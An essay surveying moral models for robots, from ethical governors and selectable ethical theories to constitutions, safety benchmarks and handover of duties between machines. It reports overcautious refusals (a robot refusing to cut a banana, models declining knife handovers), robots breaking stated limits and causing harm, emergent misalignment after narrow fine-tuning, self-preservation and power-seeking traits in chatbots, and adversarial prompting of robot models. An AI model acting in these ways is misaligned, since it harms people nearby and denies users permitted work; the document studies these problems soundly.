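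The six rules cover a patient who yells, swears, interrupts, becomes withdrawn or leaves before the session ends, and anything that endangers the patient or the caregiver. The rule for yelling uses a different threshold for each patient. The robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes, then reacts if the patient stays well above that average for long enough.

Shim and Arkin kept the governor's structure but none of its moral rules, so in effect they had a shared method and separate codes. The new rules also have a serious gap. The robot is supposed to protect the dignity of both people, yet only the safety rule covers the caregiver's conduct or welfare. A caregiver who shouted insults at a patient would not trigger any of the other five rules. A shared core with a rule against humiliating people would have covered both people.

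People outside the design team might notice such gaps. In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim describes showing videos of simulated interventions to people aged 60 or over and asking whether the robot had responded appropriately. The team used the answers to look for ways to improve the rules.

More recent governors use machine learning. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, then used it to supervise a simulated robot arm. The governor reads a description of the arm's task and calculates a risk score:

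R = 0.6 × (probability that the task is unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance)

If R reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label, and variance measures the gap between the two labels' probabilities. Variance falls as uncertainty rises, so together they always add between 0.05 and 0.1 to the score, which depends almost entirely on the first term.

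A governor that reads task descriptions could in principle supervise a robot with any kind of body, though this one is not good enough to do so. It classified about 73 per cent of the test descriptions correctly but passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, roughly a third. Its errors on new examples also grew as training went on, a sign that it was memorising its training data. A description such as "hand over the knife" also omits whether the person asking is a cook or a toddler.

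*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) addresses a different weakness of governors and ethical layers: they judge single actions or short plans. It proposes adding up a robot's deviations from acceptable behaviour over time, which it calls "mechanical guilt". This could matter in a care home, where one unnecessary reminder is harmless but forty in a day amount to harassment.

### Letting the deployer choose the theory

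*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) presents a three-layer model in which the moral theory itself can be adjusted. The top layer lists what any ethical theory must specify, including whose welfare counts, whether consequences matter, and a set of principles. The middle layer describes four theories in these terms: utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and a Christian version of divine command theory, which holds that right actions are those God wills. The bottom layer contains the version that a particular person, family or business has chosen.

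The deployer can adjust some theories more than others. Someone who picks utilitarianism may delete principles but not add any, someone who picks divine command theory may add but not delete, and someone who picks Kantianism may do neither. Rautenbach and Keet don't allow anyone to change the settings while the robot is running, because they think even small changes could lead to very different decisions.

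They illustrate the choice with Mia, an alcoholic who needs a care robot because of an injury. She is already very drunk and asks it for another drink. The robot reasons on her behalf, with these results:

| Theory | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism | Obeying would satisfy her need for esteem, but she is too drunk for her request to carry weight, and the drink would damage her health | Refuse |
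| Utilitarianism | Only Mia is involved, so the reasoning is the same | Refuse |
| Kantianism | Refusing would treat her as a means to the robot's goal of healing her | Serve the drink |
| Divine command | The Ten Commandments contain nothing about drunkenness or obeying such requests | Follow the manufacturer's setting |

The Kantian result is doubtful. Rautenbach and Keet's format includes a threshold above which a drunk person's request counts for less. They suppose that Mia is "85% drunk" and set her Kantian threshold at 50 per cent, but they apply the threshold only in the egoist argument. Kant's theory is about respect for rational choice, so a Kantian could reasonably refuse a request from someone too drunk to choose rationally.

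The model lets a robot adapt to its owner's outlook more than to its own body or job. Mia's settings could run in either a care robot or a smart home. This flexibility can be dangerous. In one of Rautenbach and Keet's examples, a smart home that detects domestic violence might call the police if it reasons on behalf of the whole family, but not if it reasons on behalf of the abusive husband. Some duties to other people must therefore be outside the deployer's control.

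Their paper specifies a way to store theories, and they worked through the cases by hand. Storing a theory does not enable a robot to apply it. A utilitarian robot still has to predict the consequences of the drink. When principles conflict, the model has no weights for deciding between them.

### Who writes the conditions?

Adapting one moral model may take as much work as writing a code for each kind of robot, because designers have to specify every context that matters. Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, doubt that designers can do this fully in advance. They argue that people and the robot may need to negotiate what counts as a context while working together. For example, a care robot with a norm about quiet hours may have to ask a nurse whether the norm still holds during a birthday party.

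This is a good reason not to expect a complete list, but separate codes have the same problem. A code written only for care robots still has to distinguish a private bedroom from a dining room. The important difference is how much of the work designers can reuse. Suppose a hospital has four kinds of robot and ten settings. Separate rules for every combination would require 40 sets. If the duties of each job don't depend on the place, and those of each place don't depend on the job, designers need only 14 sets, four for the jobs and ten for the places. Exceptions add to that number, for instance if the security robot may film in the lobby but not on the wards.

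Robots might also learn some of the conditions for themselves. *NormGym* (2026) tests this in simulation. A newcomer enters a community with a hidden norm and has 200 steps to do its own task and work out the norm from how the others behave. It can break the norm, but this brings a public sanction. The 50 norms are arbitrary, so general knowledge should help little. Such trial and error is acceptable in a simulation, but Malle, Bello and Scheutz would not want a robot to learn that way among real people.

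Two other tests help show whether written conditions are necessary and whether they work. *NormAct* (2026) tests a robot's planning software with no hint about the relevant norm, with a hint about the norm's general category, and with the norm itself. If the software behaves well only when it receives the norm, somebody still has to write the norm down. *LUDIUS* (2026) checks whether robots pay attention to the household rules they receive. It reverses the relevant rules in 11 episodes and retests the models that passed under the original ones. A model that fails the reversed version may have been following custom instead of the rules, in which case a household could not adjust it by changing its rules.

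### Can a robot afford a general rule?

The other objection is that a general rule such as "treat others as you would like to be treated", though short, may take more computation to apply than a robot can manage. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* analyzes how much computation several versions of this rule require.

In the simplest version, the robot checks each of its n possible actions against p preferences of its own, which takes about n × p steps. This is quick, but it ignores what other people may want. If the robot considers the preferences of o other agents, the number of steps rises to n × p × o. With two actions, five preferences each and the world's 8 billion people, that makes 80 billion steps, which a modern computer can do easily. It is harder to find out what people want, even when there are only six of them in a corridor.

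A third version tells the agent to apply the rule as it would want others to apply it. This is closer to what many philosophers mean, but Stenseke finds no way to calculate how much computation it would need without first having a computational description of an adult human.

Weighing consequences can take much more computing time. A robot that wants the best combination of 30 optional actions has over a billion combinations to compare, and each further action doubles the number. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues on how long it takes to check whether a plan is permissible. For rules about duties, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. For utilitarianism, the problem is "PSPACE-complete", which means that with every known method the time grows very rapidly in the hardest cases.

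Predicting what people will do requires more computation, because they respond to what they expect the robot to do. If a robot considers four possible models of other agents at each of four levels ("I think that she thinks that I think..."), it has 256 planning problems to solve, each of which is already hard. Vanderelst and Winfield avoided this extra computation by assuming that the human always believes the helper.

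Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right, but it is less damaging to general models than it sounds, because the proofs are about finding the best possible answer in the hardest cases. A working robot can choose a good answer from a few options, as the helper did with its five actions.

The results also concern the type of rule more than the number of robots that use it. A care robot with its own utilitarian code would face the same explosion in computation as a robot with a shared one. A list of duties with context conditions can serve many kinds of robot and still be quick to check, provided only a few norms are active at once. The work then falls mostly to the designers, since, as Stenseke points out, simple rules work quickly only if somebody has already gathered the knowledge that makes them reliable.

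A robot's body also affects how much work it takes to follow a rule like "do not harm others", because the work grows with the number of things the robot can do. A vacuum cleaner that can only stop, turn and go round obstacles has few actions to check, while a household robot with two hands, a kitchen and a family to look after has far more.

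## What changes when a robot is run by a large AI model?

A household robot with two hands can do too many things for its designers to write a norm for each. Since about 2022, engineers have been able to let a large AI model choose the robot's actions instead. Such a model has learned from a vast amount of text and images, including much about what people consider wrong, dangerous or rude. Designers therefore start from something like a general moral model, whichever kind of robot they are making. They still have to adapt it to the robot and check that this doesn't change anything else.

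### From text and images to a moving arm

Google DeepMind's newest robots use two models. A reasoning model processes the camera feed, talks to people and plans the steps of a task. It then passes each movement to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into motor commands (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). The company built the reasoning model on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its general-purpose models. The reasoning model was trained on the same data as other Gemini 3.5 models, plus examples of physical reasoning, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026).

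This division makes it easier to use one moral model for many bodies. Most of what depends on the body is in the motor model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that one version can learn to move a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. The reasoning model, which has to recognize that a toddler is asking for the knife, can stay the same.

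The reasoning model also keeps the behavior of the chatbot it came from. Google DeepMind found that it complied with Gemini's general safety policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash did. However, those policies are about harmful content, so a robot can comply with them and still hurt someone.

Developers have four main ways to tailor such a model:

- **Written instructions** go into the model's prompt, the text it receives before it starts work. They might give the robot's job, its lifting limit and the rules of the building.
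- **A constitution** is a document of principles. Developers can use it in training, to judge the model's answers, or put it in the prompt while the robot is running.
- **Further training**, or fine-tuning, uses examples from one job or body to change the model's internal settings.
- **Fixed physical limits** are outside the model. A separate program stops the motors if, say, someone comes within half a metre, whatever the model has planned.

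An owner can rewrite an instruction in a minute and read it back. Further training is harder to inspect because it slightly changes millions of numbers in the model.

### One broad principle or many detailed ones?

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested general against specific principles in 2023, but on chatbots. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used a training method in which an AI model's judgements replace human ratings of harm:

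1. A model writes questions that might bring out a bad trait, such as a stated desire for power.
2. A chatbot writes two answers to each question.
3. Another model reads a principle and picks the better answer.
4. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model, which can give any answer a score.
5. They train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

The specific version had four principles for each of five traits, including risk-seeking and a stated desire for self-preservation. The general version contained only the instruction to choose what was best for humanity, worded in a few different ways.

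The general preference model was slightly worse at detecting the five traits. But it detected ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human ratings, although it was given no definition of harm. Crowdworkers rated the chatbot trained with it almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on principles about particular harms, and the first chatbot expressed less desire for power. Detailed principles still gave finer control over specific harms. The broad principle worked only with the largest models, which had apparently learned enough from their training data to interpret it.

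That dependence on the training data is also the main objection to broad principles. Kundu and colleagues acknowledged that a one-line principle leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model will fill in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that developers find hard to notice before release. Detailed principles are easier for people to read, but a developer cannot assume that the model follows each one. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate whether models do.

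### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A robot has to apply its principles to what its cameras show. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025) built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether a model can do this. They used the same process to write robot constitutions.

Some of the questions began with ordinary photographs from robots and from people wearing cameras. One AI model proposed a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and another drew it in. The first model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, instructions a robot might receive in each, and rules to prevent bad outcomes. For the chainsaw picture, the instruction to pick up the saw and cut the table leg might be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. Other questions came from American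 hospital records of injuries. People made 1,140 judgements about which instructions were undesirable.

The researchers merged thousands of rules into constitutions of different lengths. They also had a model invent, for each rule, a case where it failed, and then reword the rule to cover that case. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

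In the test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was given a constitution and a scene, and had to decide whether an instruction violated the constitution. Its score was the share of its answers that matched people's. The test also ran each constitution in an "adversary" mode, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey the constitution strictly. This mode measures how much guidance the constitution itself provides, separate from the model's own moral judgments.

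| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from robot images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

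The paper's headline result is the best average, 84.3 per cent, but most of the improvement comes from the reversed mode. In normal use, the 128 rules scored only about 4 points higher than no constitution, and some of that gain may be due to the wording of the question. Without a constitution, the model was asked whether an instruction was "undesirable", which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule. Picking the best of 339 constitutions by their scores also makes the winner look better than it is.

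The two lines about a good person did slightly better in normal mode than the 128 rules, though they were only about a three-hundredth as long. This is close to what Kundu and colleagues found with chatbots. If the underlying model has decent values, a short general principle is enough for most cases, and a long list of rules mainly protects against a model that lacks those values. A robot's owner may well want that protection, since attackers have prompted robots' models into dangerous actions.

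Sermanet and colleagues also tried Anthropic's "best for humanity" principle on the injury questions. Gemini scored 91.1 per cent with it, 89.7 per cent with no constitution and 94.7 per cent with a short constitution based on robot images. The short constitution also did best with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The Three Laws lowered Gemini's score by about 2 points and raised GPT-4 Turbo's by about 1. Differences that small could easily be chance, because there were only 163 human judgements on these questions.

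Ten rounds of amendments raised the average score of a 32-rule constitution from 68.7 to 81.3 per cent but lowered that of the Three Laws from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent. The amended rules also moved towards similar general ideas, perhaps only because the same AI model wrote all the amendments and tended to repeat the same principles.

Rules written in either style can go wrong. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution required care with fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that interpreting a constitution takes common sense, and they declined to recommend a single constitution for every robot. A factory may want its robots to freeze when a person approaches, whereas a hospital needs robots that can work beside people.

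### Fitting the model to a particular body

These models had more trouble with a robot's physical limits than with its morals. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury from a written description of a risky situation about 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave each model the limits of a specific robot. For example, each arm could carry 10 kilograms, heavier objects needed both arms, and anything over 20 kilograms was too heavy. The model had to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely lift.

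The models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The best model was weakest on questions about the gripper's shape and type. A general model of that period could therefore judge that dropping a kettle on someone is bad and still choose a kettle that its gripper couldn't hold. An engineer who relied on the phrase "adjust it to each body" would have been assuming that the model could make that adjustment, which was the hardest part.

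Further training made a Gemini robotics model better at keeping to limits. Jindal and colleagues trained it on 200 pictures with worked answers that listed every object and marked whether it met the stated limit before pointing. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the leading models. Although the training was specialised, the model practised checking objects against whatever limits its instructions contained, which is useful in any kind of robot.

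A robot run by a large AI model also has to keep following its instructions through a long shift. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, gave small, older models five safety rules for a humanoid robot, such as moving at no more than 30 per cent of full speed when a person is within a metre. Each session had 100 commands and used invented sensor readings instead of a real robot. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no violations, while GPT-4o-mini had up to 13 in a session. Shortening the record of earlier commands reduced other faults in all three models but nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session.

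A model can also be too careful, for example by refusing to move when the rule only requires it to slow down. Only Gemini slowed down consistently. Bajrami and colleagues recommend leaving fixed thresholds to ordinary monitoring programs, which always apply them. They would use the language model for instructions such as "do not hand the tool blade-first", which no distance sensor can check.

Google DeepMind's later models have improved on both counts. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following physical limits and detecting people nearby. They also report that it stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human when it is unsure. For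 an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the model's ability to stop for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A robot that works near people still needs the separate program that cuts the motors.

### What happens when the model moves the robot

Recognising a danger in a picture is easier than avoiding it while doing a job. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) found that many earlier robot agents could recognise hazards but failed to plan around them. Newer models do much better, though they still cause harm.

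*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of the leading models of autumn 2026 on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a physical arm. Some tasks were harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. Others could become dangerous because of how the robot did them, as when a laptop stood between a cup and its coaster, or because something changed along the way, as when a cat jumped into the basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. In one sequence, the robot had to move a pan that was being heated and was then asked to put it in the user's hands.

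The researchers counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or created a clear risk of it, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. They then added two safeguards. The first was a written safety policy, the same for every model. The second was a separate, faster model that checked the robot's behavior against that policy and could block a task, an action or an irreversible step such as opening the gripper.

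| Model | Harmful runs in simulation, without → with safeguards | Harmful runs out of 13 on the physical arm, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

These results are good evidence for a shared policy that users can adapt. One text improved the conduct of six models from four companies, on a simulated arm with seven joints and a real one with six, without further training. The test covered only a small range of bodies, however, because both robots were table-top arms with two-fingered grippers. Zhu and colleagues also did not test the policy and the checks separately. Their records show that the check on tasks blocked about half the unsafe goals in simulation,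 and that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been given the policy, refused the rest. Some of the remaining harm came from clumsiness that no moral policy would have prevented, such as when Grok 4.7 struck the table and hit a camera.

The policy did not make the robots good at working with people. With the safeguards on, each of the four best models safely completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks, but all of them failed to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand someone a small knife. Most of the time they declined these two tasks or never started them, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Declining would be sensible for a robot that sorts parcels, but a kitchen assistant or a surgical robot would need different guidance.

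Models built for robots are not reliably safer than general ones. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more tasks than the other planners, but it completed the task unsafely in 41 per cent of its runs. RoboBrain 2.0, a model designed for robots, had a better safety record. Zhu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested two commercial robot-control services on an adapted set of 13 simulated tasks. One caused no harm but safely completed only 28 per cent of its runs. The other caused harm in 59 per cent and completed none safely. Both services specialise in movement, so their results are weak evidence of what a model with specialised moral training could do.

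### When narrow training spreads

Experiments on text models since 2025 give developers a reason to be careful about using further training to turn a general model into a care model or a guard model. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

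*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, which narrow training brings out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on a model's internal activity. Training on harmful data from four unrelated subjects shifted that activity in the same few directions. When the researchers blocked those directions during training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added the directions to a model that had received no bad training, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4 per cent. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment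 worse.

Other researchers are more cautious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as an open question and notes that the measured size of the effect depends substantially on the judge and the threshold. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish bad values from a general loss of ability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied across questions and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted where it would appear. Developers might be able to use such predictions to choose what to retest.

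All these experiments used text models, and the lessons that spread were harmful, so they do not show that training a robot on good nursing would make it behave badly elsewhere. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites earlier work in which even small amounts of harmless training data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that trains a model on thousands of ordinary deliveries should therefore check whether the model will still refuse to carry a parcel it has reason to think is a bomb. Jindal and colleagues found no significant loss of pointing accuracy after their training on 200 pictures, but pointing accuracy is different from moral conduct.

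Security work is one of the riskier jobs to train a model on, because recordings of guards would show them following and filming people and blocking them from leaving. A model might learn from these that intimidating people is acceptable. If the result with the security course also holds for robots, trainers could reduce this risk by including the reason for each action, such as a break-in a few minutes earlier. Nobody seems to have tested this on a robot.

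These findings weaken one argument for type-specific models, which is that a mistake in one job stays in that job. A fault in LADYBIRD's decision tree could affect only how the vacuum cleaner treats insects. A large model given extra training for one job is still a general model, and its behavior may have changed in situations its developers had no reason to test. Instructions and run-time constitutions avoid this problem because they don't change the model's internal settings, and the developer can delete them if they work badly.

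### What the companies' own documents say

Anthropic trains its mainline, general-access Claude models with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which acknowledges that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating how those models can meet the document's core objectives. In effect, it accepts that specialised models may need different guidance but wants them to keep a common core.

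Anthropic prefers broad principles for reasons similar to those in the debate about robots. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company argues that models need to understand the reasons behind their guidance to use good judgement in new situations. People can't anticipate every situation when they write a rule, and a model that follows one rigidly may do the wrong thing. The company grants that specific rules make conduct more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few "hard constraints" for behaviour with especially high stakes.

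OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes the intended behaviour of the models behind all its products. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's reason is that if it trained models to do whatever is best for humanity, it would be deciding moral questions for everybody.

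*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want. The company also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, because more capable models need judgement in cases that instructions don't cover.

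The developer of the delivery robot in the corridor might have told it only to carry parcels and avoid obstacles. A model that followed the wording would steer around the woman on the floor. But hardly any developer would want the robot to leave her there, so a model faithful to the developer's intent should call for help, even if the developer had not foreseen her fall. The same model could run the care robot on different instructions.

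Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these documents for general-purpose models, but developers can connect such models to a robot, as Zhu and colleagues did. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water because the user asked it to put "the item on the left" there. The model inspected the bowl and left the phone alone once it had the shared safety policy and the extra checks. A principle about avoiding harm was of little use until something prompted the model to check what the item was and what water would do to it.

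Google DeepMind, which builds models for robots, limits their use by type of work. Its terms for Gemini Robotics ER 2 forbid safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transportation, where a fault could foreseeably kill or injure someone. A company could use the model to tidy a room or fetch a snack, but not to run a self-driving car or look after patients. Google DeepMind also says that it has not tested its models on every make of robot and that users are responsible for using them safely, so whoever builds or buys a robot has to do much of the work of fitting the model to it.

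## What happens when a robot changes its job, body or surroundings?

A robot's moral model may need refitting when the robot gets a second job, when its software moves into another machine, or when it starts work in a new building. These changes mostly affect general-purpose robots, which are sold for many jobs and places. After such a change, a type-specific model may no longer match what the robot does, while a general model may not detect the change.

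### What humanoids do in late 2026

The best-known general-purpose robots are humanoids, which have a roughly human shape. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipped between July and September 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working.

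Humanoid robots in factories have narrow jobs. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, where a robot from the company Figure placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions for the robot. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid in California but does not expect to deliver any to customers until late 2027, because of problems with its hands, durability and AI.

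Homes are harder, because every home is different. In September 2026, Figure sent robots into 30 homes they had never entered to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, chores they had practised elsewhere. Salvador reports that they completed 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version that had not first learned from Figure's data on human behaviour. According to a Chinese news report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a trial failed if a person had to intervene even once for safety. The test is good evidence that a humanoid can do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar house without a remote operator, but not of what it would do if a toddler climbed into the bed it was making.

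Another company, 1X, is taking orders for a home robot called NEO. In a 2025 test with a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously (Fortune, 2025). 1X's product page, *NEO*, now describes the robot as autonomous by default, and owners can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely through any chore it doesn't know. Publicity is a poor guide to how much robots do alone. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers and found that three, all from Figure, had a label stating that the robot was acting by itself, while five had no label either way.

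The NEO page describes physical safety features, including a soft body and covered joints, but gives no rule for what NEO should do if a visitor collapses or a child asks for a knife. 1X has also promised "no go" zones and a way to blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. The company may have fuller rules that it hasn't published. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told NVIDIA that robots have to "live and learn among us" to behave as people want. A robot might well learn to hold a door open for an elderly person this way, but its buyer can't check in advance what it will learn.

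### The design and the particular machine

Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. The word "the" is a type, and each "the" printed in a newspaper is a token of it. In *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, Arnold and Scheutz apply the distinction to robots. A model of care robot is a type, and an individual robot that has a scratched arm and has learned how a particular resident likes to get out of the bath is a token of it.

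A moral model normally belongs to a type of robot, since the maker installs the same one in every machine of that type, but much of the information needed to apply it belongs to the individual robot, or token. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a resident asking why she should go for a walk. Any care robot could answer that walking is good for the circulation, but only one that knows her could point out that she didn't exercise yesterday, or remember that she can't have too much sun. If the home replaces that robot with an identical one whose memory is empty, the new robot will follow the same principles but give her worse advice.

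People also become attached to individual robots. Some owners of damaged robot vacuum cleaners and soldiers who used bomb-disposal robots in Iraq have wanted their own machine back instead of a copy that worked equally well. Arnold and Scheutz think designers should prepare people for a robot's replacement and pass important information and history to the robot or person that takes over.

A promise is harder to pass on than a memory because it creates a duty. Suppose a care robot promises on Friday to remind a resident to ring her sister on Sunday, and the home replaces the robot on Saturday. If Miller is right that only people can be accountable for what a robot does, the care home made the promise through its robot and must still keep it, whereas nobody would have to if the promise belonged to the machine. The new robot should therefore receive a list of outstanding promises along with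 the resident's medical notes.

Secrets need more care. Arnold and Scheutz mention a resident who counts on one robot to remind her of fading private memories without sharing them with anyone else. She may want the robot to pass those memories to a single successor, provided somebody tells her, but copying them to every robot in the building would betray her trust.

Whether a robot is replaceable also affects how much danger it should accept. A road-repair robot might be right to wreck itself to save a child if the council has ten more. Arnold and Scheutz contrast this with a rescue robot that is working among collapsing buildings and may be the only machine able to reach the next victim. Each robot therefore needs information about whether a replacement is available.

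### A second job or a new body

Robots have already begun to change jobs. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes moving the same body and AI model design from industrial logistics to household chores, which tested dexterity. A change of job is morally harder when both jobs involve the same people.

Suppose a retirement home uses one humanoid robot as a carer by day and a guard by night. With type-specific models, the home needs two codes and a way of switching between them. If the switch happens at ten o'clock and a woman falls at 9.58, the robot responds as a carer for two minutes and then as a guard, checking who she is. The robot could instead choose the code that fits the situation, but then it has to recognise its context, which separate codes were supposed to make unnecessary and which gets harder with each job added.

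A robot with a general model would keep its duty to the woman after ten o'clock, but it might carry over too much from its earlier job. It may have learned at her bedside that she drinks. As a guard, it should not mention this to the night manager unless the woman is in danger.

A new body raises different problems. Popa (2026), in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*, reports that Robot.com, which started with delivery robots, has launched a wheeled humanoid that runs on another company's AI. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, describes a more extreme change, in which NEO's head would sit on a mantelpiece without its body and control the home's devices. If the complete robot had promised to help its owner up after a fall, the head couldn't keep that promise, though it could still call an ambulance. It should tell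 the owner this before she needs help.

The table sets out what should carry over in each case, on the view that the people who run the robot owe its duties.

| | Same machine, new job | New machine, same job |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to a user | Keep them, or hand them to whoever takes over the old job | The new machine keeps them, or tells the user that it can't |
| Private information | Stays with the old job, except in an emergency | Passes to the new machine, with the user's knowledge |
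| Special permissions, such as filming | End with the old job | Pass to the new machine |
| Limits on speed, force and load | Check them against the new surroundings | Set them again from scratch |

Either kind of moral model could follow this table, but a company with type-specific models would have to write matching handover rules into each one.

### One controller with several bodies

A single program can also run several bodies at once. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that Amazon's warehouse robots, which share information and navigate together, are better described as one system with many parts than as many robots. If one controller ran all four robots in the retirement home, it could leave the care robot with the woman on the floor, send the security robot to open the front door for the ambulance, and let the delivery robot keep delivering medicine. The duty to get help would belong to the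 whole system, so it would make little sense to ask whether the delivery robot had a duty to stop.

An instruction to one body would then apply to all of them. If a resident tells the care robot to leave her bedroom for privacy, the controller shouldn't keep watching through the vacuum cleaner under her bed. But she may not know that the two are connected. Arnold and Scheutz recall the film *Her*, in which a man is dismayed to learn that the operating system he has grown close to has thousands of other relationships. A resident who confides in a care robot could be similarly dismayed to learn that its controller also runs the guard at the entrance, so the home should tell her beforehand.

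A separate moral code for each kind of robot is awkward when one controller runs several kinds. Designers could still give each body its own rules, but the controller would need a further rule for when those rules conflict. For example, a controller that runs both a security robot and a care robot might learn something that the security rules require it to report and the care rules require it to keep secret.

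### Robots with different codes in the same building

A building may also contain robots from several makers, each with its own moral code. The robots can all follow their codes correctly and still produce a bad result together. Suppose an alarm goes off because of a suspected intruder. The security robot locks the corridor doors while the care robot is trying to take a breathless resident through them to a nurse, so the resident can't get through.

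Robots' codes can also leave none of them responsible for someone who needs help. If the delivery robot's code lets it drive on when a more capable robot is present, and the security robot's code leaves medical matters to the carers, both may pass the woman in the corridor without calling anyone. A message from one robot to another would solve this only if the sender stayed responsible until the other robot confirmed that it had taken over.

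Residents may learn to exploit differences between the robots' rules. Someone who cannot get a painkiller from the care robot before it is due might ask the delivery robot, which is carrying a box of them and perhaps has no rule about doctors' consent.

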